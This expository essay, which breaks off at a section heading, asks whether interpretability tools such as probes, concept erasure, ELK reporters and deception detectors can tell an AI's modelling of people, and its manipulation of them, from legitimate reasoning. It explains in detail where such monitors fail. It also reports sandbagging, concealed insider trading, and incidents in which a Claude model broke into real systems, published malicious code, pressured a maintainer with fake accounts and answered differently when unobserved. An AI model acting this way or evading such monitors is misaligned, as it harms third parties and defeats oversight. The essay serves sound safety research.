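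The unexplained remainder could contain many concepts. Suppose a dictionary explains 80 per cent of the variation in a model's activations, and a concept like the reviewer's impatience accounts for 0.1 per cent. The other 20 per cent has room for 200 concepts of that size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which studies dictionaries trained on a single domain, hypothesises that much of the remainder consists of linear features that the autoencoder has not learned. If so, an overseer could do better with a dictionary trained on text about reviewers and inspectors. She could also train probes on the remainder, but she would again have to name what she was looking for.

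### Using a probe to certify a removal

Developers who have tried to remove information about reviewers from a network might train a new probe to check that it is gone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that the probe's score cannot settle the matter. (This is Abhinav Kumar, not Garrabrant's co-author Ramana Kumar.)

The proof assumes conditions that favor the probe. The activations divide neatly into numbers that depend on the concept and numbers that depend on the network's main task, and a linear probe could predict the concept perfectly from the first group alone. The probe is chosen to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. If the task numbers line up with the concept for the examples closest to the boundary, the probe will still give the task numbers some weight, because this widens the gap.

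A probe for hurried reviewers may partly be detecting the type of bridge. Suppose hurried reviewers get 80 per cent of the footbridges and patient ones get 80 per cent of the road bridges. Even after the concept of a hurried reviewer has been perfectly removed from a network, a probe could still predict the reviewer correctly 80 per cent of the time from the type of bridge. The probe could get the same score on a network that had kept some information about the reviewer. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, two such networks can exist and training can favour the one that keeps the concept, because it does better on the main task.

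They found the same pattern in practice. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, while an adversary tried to detect negative words such as "nobody". The adversary's accuracy levelled off at a value that varied with the correlation between negative words and contradictions, as it would have if the removal had succeeded, but the model still relied on the negative words.

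Deleting what a probe finds can also damage the model. Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers trained not to use a concept, then repeatedly deleted the directions that a probe for the concept identified. This should have made no difference, but wherever the task and the concept were correlated, accuracy fell to chance on sentence pairs and below 60 per cent on two collections of tweets. On artificial text, the early deletions made the classifier depend on a concept it had previously ignored. These results weaken the evidence from the deletion experiments that Elazar and colleagues ran in 2021, since a model may do worse after a deletion only because the probe mistakenly picked up task information.

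Kumar and colleagues suggest checking the cases that break the correlation, which here are road bridges with hurried reviewers and footbridges with patient ones. Let A be the system's accuracy on these, and A* the accuracy of a comparison system trained on problems that all have the same kind of reviewer. Their score is

spuriousness = |1 − A / A*|.

If A is 0.72 and A* is 0.90, the score is 0.2, and the system is probably relying on the reviewer's identity. This check is more useful than a probe to an overseer because it measures what the system does with the information, but it still covers only one named concept at a time.

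### What exact erasure guarantees

For linear probes, there is a way to make removal exact. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average activation. For reviewers, the condition is

average of a over hurried reviewers = average of a over patient reviewers.

The proof relies on the fact that the usual penalties for wrong predictions are convex. A linear probe's average penalty is therefore at least as large as it would be if we replaced every activation with its group's average. If the two groups have the same average, the probe would then receive the same input for both and could do no better than guessing.

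The method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(a) = a − W⁺PW(a − ā).

Here ā is the overall average, and W rescales the activations so they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With only two groups, the formula removes at most one direction.

LEACE, a method for erasing linearly encoded information, was used to remove gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. Logistic probes could then only guess at gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Erasing parts of speech from every layer of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model in turn raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An overseer could likewise erase information about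 reviewers while the model designs a bridge. If the design stayed as good, that would be decent evidence that the model did not need the information in linear form.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes. In the pedestrian example, both stored bits average one half whichever way she means to go. LEACE would therefore leave them unchanged, and a small neural network could still read her intention from them.

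*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even linear readers can recover some information after erasure, because the guarantee applies to all the cases pooled together and may fail within one part of the task. Suppose an activation is +1 for hurried reviewers of footbridges and patient reviewers of road bridges, and −1 for the other two groups. If the four groups are the same size, the activation averages zero for both hurried and patient reviewers, but a linear reader applied only to the footbridge cases can tell the two apart perfectly.

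Something like this may have happened with the biographies. Before erasure, the profession classifier's success rates for men and women in the same profession differed by 0.198, averaged across professions. Erasure reduced the gap to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased activations.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes that a ranking can be informative even when two groups have the same average score. If nine in ten hurried reviewers score 1, the tenth scores −9 and every patient reviewer scores 0, both averages are zero. Yet a randomly chosen hurried reviewer scores higher than a patient one 90 per cent of the time.

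*LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to store the concept in a nonlinear form. It conjectures that editing activations to stop every nonlinear probe from recovering the concept would also destroy other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the network could encrypt the concept. The method also needs labelled examples, which nobody can supply for "anything about people".

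### Explanations that fit too easily

The developers might try to show that the whole network follows an algorithm that uses only loads and stresses, instead of searching it for reasoning about people. But more than one explanation may fit. Suppose the network approves a beam whenever the stress is below half of what the steel can bear. It may be applying a safety margin, or predicting the decision of an inspector who rejects anything above half. Both explanations include a yes-or-no step that gives the same answer as the other's for each beam, so overwriting that step has the same effect under either. To tell which is right, the developers would have to change the inspector's standard and see whether the network's answers change.

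*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that many algorithms can match a single network, and proves a broader one about a common test of whether a network follows an algorithm. In this test, researchers choose a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's steps and back. They use it to overwrite one step with its value from another input, then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers allow only linear maps.

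If any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm that solves the task passes this test perfectly on every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
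- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly realistic for a language model, and the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues supports the one about distinct activations. Because the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's steps from them by itself, whatever the network does with them.

Sutter and colleagues tried this on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, the answer was "Juana". The researchers could match an algorithm for this task to models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learned the task. The match was perfect even for models with random weights.

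With maps this flexible, the developers could match their bridge designer to an algorithm that contains no people, and a critic could match the same network to one that predicts the inspector, so neither would learn much about the network. If both sides use only linear maps, a failed search for the inspector shows that the network doesn't represent him linearly, but it could still represent him in another way. Some linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports maps that link causally unrelated features to imitate the step a researcher expected, making the gender of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

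The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Researchers might be unable to learn it from limited data, and it might fail on new inputs. The Pythia maps did work on examples held back from training, but the task was very narrow. As the largest model learned the task, simpler maps began to work, and linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training. The complexity of the map required is therefore some evidence of whether the network really follows the algorithm.

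### Searches that take too long

The developers could also look for a circuit, a set of units that reproduces the system's output on every possible input, in which no unit responds to people. If they found one, they could show that the other units made no difference to the result. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to find such circuits. Their proofs apply to plain layered networks, which are also a component of transformers.

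Given a list of prompts with hurried reviewers and a list without, a computer can quickly find any unit whose activation is above a threshold for every prompt in the first list and below it for every prompt in the second. It is much harder to find a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's output on even one input. That problem is NP-complete, so no known method keeps the running time manageable for large networks in the worst case. A network with only 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible sets of units. The search remains hard in shallower networks, and even when the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest.

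Finding a circuit that works on every possible input belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still, because it also requires confirming that no input makes the circuit fail. Researchers can translate the single-input version into a problem called satisfiability, which existing software often solves well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues found that this method isn't available for the all-inputs version. They think this difference between the two versions partly explains why circuits that look correct on a test set often fail elsewhere.

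### Does the worst case matter?

These theorems concern networks that could exist, and trained networks may be much easier to interpret. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly observed high-level concepts in deep networks behaving approximately like linear directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable in a nonlinear form, although researchers had found such forms in small networks trained to repeat sequences.

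That is a good but limited reply to Sutter and colleagues, because researchers mostly search with linear tools and so are least likely to find nonlinear variables. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the hard searches easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

Ordinary training doesn't particularly reward a network for hiding its information about reviewers, let alone encrypting it. The worst case is more relevant to a network that developers have trained against a detector, as in the credit-scoring example.

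### A clean result expires

All of this applies only to the system on the day of the test. As Shah warned, a vastly more capable system with no model of humans today could acquire one later while seeking resources.

Less ambitious systems can change too. Further training alters the weights and can also make the detector unreliable, as it did with Dingeto's probes. A system can also learn about people while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the bridge designer keeps notes on the panel's comments about each rejected plan. After fifty rejections, the notes are a fair guide to what the panel likes. When the system reads them, its activations will carry information that the network did not contain when the developers tested it.

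The developers could wipe the system's notes after every project, but it would also forget what it had learned about bridges. If they kept the notes, they would have to retest the system after each update and each batch of comments. Retesting works only if the system needs more time to learn about people and act on that knowledge than passes between tests, and Shah thought a very capable system could learn very quickly. A monitor that ran all the time would close the gap between tests, but anything it missed would be happening on a real bridge.

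## Is manipulation harder to detect than thinking about people?

Garrabrant's second claim was that overseers cannot tell manipulation from legitimate uses of a model of humans, because both rely on the same knowledge of people.

Suppose a system has designed a bridge and estimates a 40 per cent chance that it meets the safety standard. It can send the reviewer either of two summaries. Summary A puts a worrying wind test on the first page, and the system predicts that it will leave him 45 per cent confident in the bridge. Summary B puts the test in an appendix and would leave him 80 per cent confident. Write c for the system's own confidence and r(x) for the confidence it expects him to have after reading summary x. A helpful system tries to give him an accurate picture, while a manipulative one tries to get the bridge approved:

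helpful: choose the x that minimises |r(x) − c|

manipulative: choose the x that maximises r(x).

The helpful system sends A and the manipulative one sends B. Both made the same predictions about the reviewer, so a probe for those predictions would give the same reading on both. With a better bridge, say c = 0.85, both systems would send B, so this choice wouldn't distinguish them either.

But the formulas also suggest a way to tell the systems apart, because only the helpful system's choice depends on c. An overseer could overwrite c with 0.85, leave the predictions about the reviewer alone, and see whether the system switches from A to B. So "no hope" is too strong in principle. In practice, she would first have to find c. A network that models its reviewer contains at least two estimates of the bridge's safety, its own and the one it expects him to reach, and she would need to know which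 was which.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the best-known version of this problem, in which a hypothetical AI runs a building designed to protect a diamond. Its predictor uses camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. A search program tries many sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the forecast footage. A sequence that ends with a thief taking the diamond and feeding the camera a false image would look excellent.

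To forecast that false image, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training an extra output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People cannot supply answers for the cases that fool them, but they can train the reporter on simpler cases, where a weak AI controls the building and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it still answers honestly in harder ones.

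Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's estimate into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
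|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, footage accurate | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond stolen, theft visible | "No" | "No" |
| Diamond stolen, footage convincingly faked | "No" | "Yes" |

The training examples come only from situations that people can judge, where the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people mislabel 5 of 1,000 examples, the simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels while the translator matches 995. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, and they had no argument that this one would avoid producing the simulator. They do not claim that training would produce it.

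The bridge overseer has the same difficulty. If she trains a probe for "the bridge is safe" on bridges that reviewers judged correctly, the bridge's actual safety, c, and the reviewers' judgment, r(x), will agree in her examples, so the probe may learn either one.

Christiano and colleagues ask about physical facts rather than what the AI is trying to do, which makes their problem easier than Garrabrant's in one respect. An overseer who could reliably learn that the bridge had failed its wind test would not need to work out why the system had put the test in an appendix. But she would have to think of asking about the wind test, and the answer would protect her only against manipulation that depends on a false belief.

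The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that compares two situations with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. The simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ. This rules out the pure simulator, but a reporter could also get the reward if its answer depended on some irrelevant hidden fact, such as the colour of the thief's shoes.

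### Hiding people from the reporter

A reporter can simulate a person only if it has a model of one. In 2021 Christiano considered hiding information about people, and some details of the training process, from the whole system, and noted that this resembled Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal. If a system already has a good model of people, training may reuse it to predict their answers, because this is easier than learning to translate the system's own knowledge. Without such a model, honest answers might be easier to learn.

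He had several doubts about this. Some information would leak in anyway, as it does from drawings of footbridges. Training the reporter would also reveal a great deal, because each labelled example shows what a person concluded from a piece of footage, and enough examples show how people interpret footage in general. He was also uneasy about any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out.

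Christiano decided that hiding information was probably not a good solution, though he might return to it if other approaches failed. He preferred methods that would work even on a system with a good model of people. An entrant in the contest suggested a narrower version, in which training would discourage only the reporter from modelling minds.

### Alice's opinion of the film

If human labels cause the problem, researchers could try to find out what a model knows without using any. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method for this called contrast-consistent search. It takes a yes-or-no question and gives the model two versions of the text, one ending in each answer. A probe reads the activations for each version and outputs a probability that the answer is true, p⁺ for one and p⁻ for the other. Training minimises

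L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second penalises a probe for assigning 50 per cent to both. Burns and colleagues expected that a model's knowledge would fit this pattern and that few other things in the model would.

Many things fit it, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) showed. The researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, stated her randomly chosen opinion of each review, and asked what the model thought.

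Suppose a hostile review comes with the line "Alice thinks it is positive". A probe that tracks the review itself outputs p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1, while one that tracks Alice's opinion outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. Both have zero loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same holds for any property that divides the questions into two groups, so the formula does not favor probes that track the truth.

The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion accurately but did badly on the reviews, which they had classified well when the prompt did not mention her. Two other methods that use no labels, one based on clustering and one on the main direction of variation in the activations, also picked up Alice's opinion. When the researchers replaced her opinion with a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

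This is a small version of the vault problem. The review corresponds to the diamond, and Alice's opinion to what a person watching the footage would believe. A researcher who thought the probe had found the model's knowledge would actually be reading what the model had been told about Alice's view. Chinchilla's activations still contained information about the review, since they separated first by Alice's opinion and then, less clearly, by the review. The probes picked up the larger difference.

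The prompt strongly encourages the model to copy Alice. A model trained to follow instructions gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. A subtler version didn't state Alice's answers but described her general outlook, which affected how she would classify texts about companies. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes still learned her opinion of those texts. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

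With labels, researchers can separate a fact from a person's belief about it, as Zhu and colleagues did with the milk in the pitcher and Noor's belief about it. An auditor of the bridge designer could do the same by planting flaws in some designs and hiding them from the reviewers, so that the truth and the reviewers' beliefs differ. But she could only plant flaws that people can think of and understand, so she would not know whether the probe still worked on a flaw that no engineer could recognise.

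### Probes for deliberate lies

Researchers have made more progress on lies about things that people can check. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect when a model intends to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the labelled examples were made. The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. They then supply the same statement in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and leave out its last few words when they collect the activations. The label records only which instruction they used. Since the remaining words of the statement are identical, the probe has to learn what the instruction changed inside the model.

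Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probes on richer cases, in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The AUC was above 0.96. When they set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, their probe detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

These results are direct evidence against "no hope". A trader who reports to a manager has reason to think about what the manager will believe, whether or not the trader is honest. A detector for models of humans might therefore have responded to both honest and deceptive answers, but the probe distinguished between them.

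False alarms would still be a problem in practice. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch about 97 of them but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stressed that such probes were not yet robust, as *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes.

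Natarajan and colleagues tested the original instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, using ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, and found much larger weaknesses. They also wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment and lying under pressure. The table gives the AUC for some of the tests.

| Test | Original instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
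| Lying when told to | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

A score of 0.374 means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. The right-hand column also makes the probe look better than it is, because Natarajan and colleagues tried all the instructions on each test and reported the best result. When they used a few held-back examples to choose one pair of instructions for all the tests, the average was 0.721.

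The activations did contain the information needed to detect deception, since probes trained on examples from the same test reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests. It is harder to find training examples that resemble the deception an overseer will meet. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 71 per cent of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the facts used.

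A probe can also learn something other than deception. Natarajan and colleagues cite work in which such probes flagged fiction and role-play, as one might expect when the training instructions begin with "Pretend". *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography detected its lies about science or history with an AUC of 1.000. But the deceptive responses shared a template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

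Lies are convenient for this research because there is a clear method for producing them. Researchers choose a fact the model knows, give the model an instruction or a motive to deny it, and check the answer. No such method exists for the bridge designer's Summary B, in which every sentence may be true. An honest engineer might also put the wind test in an appendix, because reviewers like short summaries. To label Summary B as manipulative, a researcher would have to know what the reviewer would have believed after a different summary, and also what the system was trying to achieve. An experiment with two groups of reviewers could show how the summary changed their beliefs, but the system's goal is what the probe was supposed to detect.

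### Internal evidence in real investigations

In 2026, investigators examined models' internals to study misbehaviour that nobody had planned. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside machines installed it.

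Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it could reach was a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation for the attacks. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Investigators then looked for signs that the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. They found 234 actions where its written reasoning called the environment simulated. For 44 of these, a natural language autoencoder's description suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. In one case, the model wrote about filling in a test card at a simulated checkout, and the description mentioned a real checkout page.

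They also used a tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Words such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated and at 8.2 per cent in similar control sentences.

Anthropic considers this evidence only weakly suggestive and inconclusive on its own. A "real" checkout page, for instance, may just mean one that works. When investigators asked Mythos 5 about its actions and it called them harmless, rationalisation came up repeatedly in the descriptions of 103 out of 2,430 answers, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that such a phrase might only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

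Experiments on the model's behaviour were more informative. Investigators replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package and added evidence that the systems were real. The model then said they might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent. This resembles the test proposed for the bridge designer, except that the investigators changed the belief by editing the text instead of the activations. Because the model's choices did not change with its stated belief, that belief probably did not determine them. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route.

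The model's answers also depended on its audience. It admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its ordinary answers, and in 27 per cent when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

None of this shows that Mythos 5 was trying to manipulate the investigators. The clearest case of manipulation that year targeted a software maintainer instead. During another security exercise, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. In its incident report, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

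*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) analyses what the model did and wrote in simulated versions of the incident. It reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Nobody needed to read the model's activations to recognise the fake accounts as manipulation. A helpful contributor would also think about what might persuade a maintainer, but would not invent supporters.

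### Influence without a lie

The claim that there is "no hope" of detecting manipulation has not held up for deliberate lies about facts that a model knows. Probes can often separate these lies from honest answers if the training examples resemble the lie. In a general language model, such a probe may even be more useful than a detector for thinking about people, because the model also thinks about people during so much of its honest work. Garrabrant was wrong that this kind of manipulation is harder to detect than thinking about people.

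His pessimism is still reasonable for deception that people cannot check. When researchers train a probe on cases that reviewers understand, they cannot yet rule out that the probe has learned to track what the reviewers believe instead of what is true.

Detection of influence through true statements is largely untested. A model could influence a reviewer this way by choosing which results to mention, flattering him, raising a problem when he is too tired to pursue it, or shifting his views a little in each of a hundred conversations. The closest results in Natarajan and colleagues' study come from the instructions about concealment, which raised the AUC for deliberate underperformance to 0.657. An overseer would need a much higher AUC, and doing badly on a test is much simpler than slanting a long technical argument.

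A model can also mislead someone without intending to. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model may have cherry-picked evidence only because one-sided answers scored well. If so, even a perfectly accurate probe for deceptive intent would find nothing, though the reader would be just as misinformed.

A feature with a relevant label would not settle these cases either. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Such features could be active when a model reads about a con artist or checks its own draft for undue pressure.

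None of these experiments tests the hardest form of Garrabrant's claim. To test that, researchers could train two bridge-designing systems with the same reviewers, rewarding one for how accurate the reviewers' final beliefs were and the other for how often the reviewers approved its designs. They could then take the cases where both systems sent the same summary and give the activations to a team that did not know which system was which. If the team could identify the system rewarded for approval, even with new reviewers and new kinds of bridge, it would have made the distinction that Garrabrant thought hopeless.

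## How much of a network's structure can be read at all?

Whether a team could pass such a test depends partly on how orderly trained networks are inside. If a bridge-designing model stores information about reviewers in a few recognisable parts, the team can look for those parts, but better tools may not help much if the information is scattered and mixed with everything else. Researchers have disagreed about which arrangement to expect since before large language models existed.

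### Opaque first, partly transparent later

In October 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI discussed the institute's strategy with three outsiders, including Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist there and now the head of Anthropic. One topic was an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. According to MIRI's summary, which all the participants approved, Steinhardt and Amodei thought it "should not be too hard" to examine an oracle's internal state. Yudkowsky replied that a program's internal state is often opaque to people at first, and that they make it partly transparent only later.

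In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei says of learned perceptual systems that "you can't understand internally exactly what the system is doing", but he doubts that this makes them dangerous.

Yudkowsky's description fits the next thirteen years better. Researchers trained very capable language models before they could say much about what went on inside them, and they have since learned to read some of it. But "partly transparent" covers a wide range, and most of the later argument has been about where networks fall within it.

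In 2021 Garrabrant expected "giant spaghetti code", which puts them near the bottom. Spaghetti code is programmers' slang for a program so tangled that nobody can understand one part without following all the others. There is reason to expect this of networks because training adjusts weights to reduce errors, and an untidy network that gives the right answers scores as well as a tidy one. Human programmers divide their work into labelled parts because they or their colleagues will have to read it again. If a system needs to estimate a reviewer's patience at three points in a calculation, training may well produce three separate estimates.

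### Reasons to expect order

Chris Olah and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* (2020) that networks are more like readable programs than this suggests. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Its weights show that one unit detects cars by adding up evidence from a window detector in the upper part of its view and a wheel detector in the lower part. They called such a group of connected units a circuit and suggested that similar circuits form in different networks.

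Their strongest evidence came a year later. The team worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves, then set the weights of a small network by hand to follow that explanation. The small network detected curves in much the same way. Few explanations in this field have passed a test this hard. But curves are about the simplest thing a vision network detects, and nobody has hand-built a detector for something as complex as a human reviewer.

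The circuits work doesn't explain why a network should settle on concepts that people share. John Wentworth, an independent safety researcher, offered a reason in 2021, which he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of gas contains more than 10²² molecules, but almost everything about them that affects the other side of the room fits into a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. If X is the full state of the gas, Y is something far away and f(X) is the short summary, then

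P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

at least approximately. Wentworth's guess was that most physical systems have summaries like this, that human concepts mostly correspond to them, and that many kinds of learning system will find them, because nothing else about the system is much use at a distance.

People might well have such summaries too. "She thinks the umbrella is in the café" predicts a pedestrian's route without mentioning her neurons. If any good predictor of people ends up representing something like beliefs, overseers at least know what kind of thing to look for. Participants in the 2013 meeting disagreed about a related case, that of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose doctors had diagnosed a persistent vegetative state. Steinhardt, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky thought that whether she was a person was a question about a natural category, and Yudkowsky thought it was not. An overseer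 can tolerate hard cases at the edge of the category, since a bridge reviewer is clearly a person. It would be more awkward if the most useful summary of a reviewer were something like "approves 80 per cent of reports under thirty pages", which predicts his verdicts without mentioning his beliefs.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the convergence claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They took about 1,000 pictures with captions, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and asked whether both kinds of model treated the same items as similar. For each item they found the ten nearest neighbours by each model's activations and calculated

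alignment = (neighbours on both lists) / 10,

averaged over all the items. Language models that predicted text better also agreed better with the vision models, although neither had seen the other's kind of data. The highest score was only about 0.16, however. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but more than four in five neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a genuine difference.

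If models converge, researchers could use one system to develop a detector for reasoning about people and expect it to work on the next with modest changes. But convergence wouldn't guarantee that people can understand the concepts the models share. For example, two strong chess programs might share a concept that grandmasters have no word for.

### Reasons to expect a mess

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) think this optimism is premature. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, they compared pairs of tiny networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the variations they liked. The researchers trained the other in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished picture.

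The networks produced nearly identical pictures but represented them differently. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. In the conventionally trained one, changing a single weight tended to distort several parts of the skull at once, and the network did not seem to have learned that the two sides of a face match. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured, because it splits one idea into unconnected pieces, and entangled, because ideas that should be separate interfere with each other.

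This shows that a correct output doesn't guarantee well-organized internal representations, but it is weak evidence about language models. A network that only has to draw one closed mouth doesn't need to represent mouths as things that open, whereas a language model has to handle millions of stories about people. The attention heads that Sahin and colleagues studied seem to show the opposite of fracture, since Qwen used many of the same heads for beliefs, photographs and Python variables.

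But even occasional fracturing could mislead an overseer. She could find one representation of the reviewer's patience, delete it, see the design change, and conclude that she had fixed the problem while two other copies remained. Her detector would still be useful for raising alarms, because it only has to find one copy.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a more general objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but researchers want an account of the model that a person can hold in mind, which Hendrycks and Hiscott put at about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such a short account were accurate, they argue, someone could presumably have built a far smaller model. An account can be shorter if it leaves out rare cases, but those are often the cases where something goes wrong.

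They also cite past results as support. Researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different collection of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla answered one kind of question, but the team's explanation fitted less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

The compression argument correctly rules out understanding a whole model from a page of notes. It is a weaker objection to a large atlas that people consult in parts, as they already do with genomes and the source code of operating systems. It has little bearing on whether a model is thinking about its reviewer, because that is a yes-or-no question, and answering it doesn't require a summary of everything else the model knows.

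Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend an approach close to what Garrabrant's coarse distinction needs. They start from broad patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists start from weather systems rather than molecules, and they report using such patterns to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Reasoning about people is a clear example of a broad pattern. An overseer should worry about their point on rare cases, because a rule against such reasoning fails if the exceptions occur when it matters.

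### Superposition

For most of the past decade, the leading reason to think networks hard to read was the superposition hypothesis, according to which they store more features than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. A layer with two neurons has room for two directions at right angles, so it seems able to store two independent features. But suppose it gives three features the directions

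v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by its direction and adds up the results, which gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. A rule that turns negative totals into zero removes the errors. When the first two features are present together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works as long as the features rarely occur at the same time, and in thousands of dimensions there is room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions.

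Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that small artificial networks learn arrangements like this, which make single neurons hard to interpret. In the example, the second neuron responds positively to one feature and negatively to another, and the two features need have nothing in common except that they seldom occur together. Researchers call a neuron that responds to apparently unrelated things polysemantic. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition explains such neurons, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them, and they developed sparse autoencoders to do so.

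### "Already clean"

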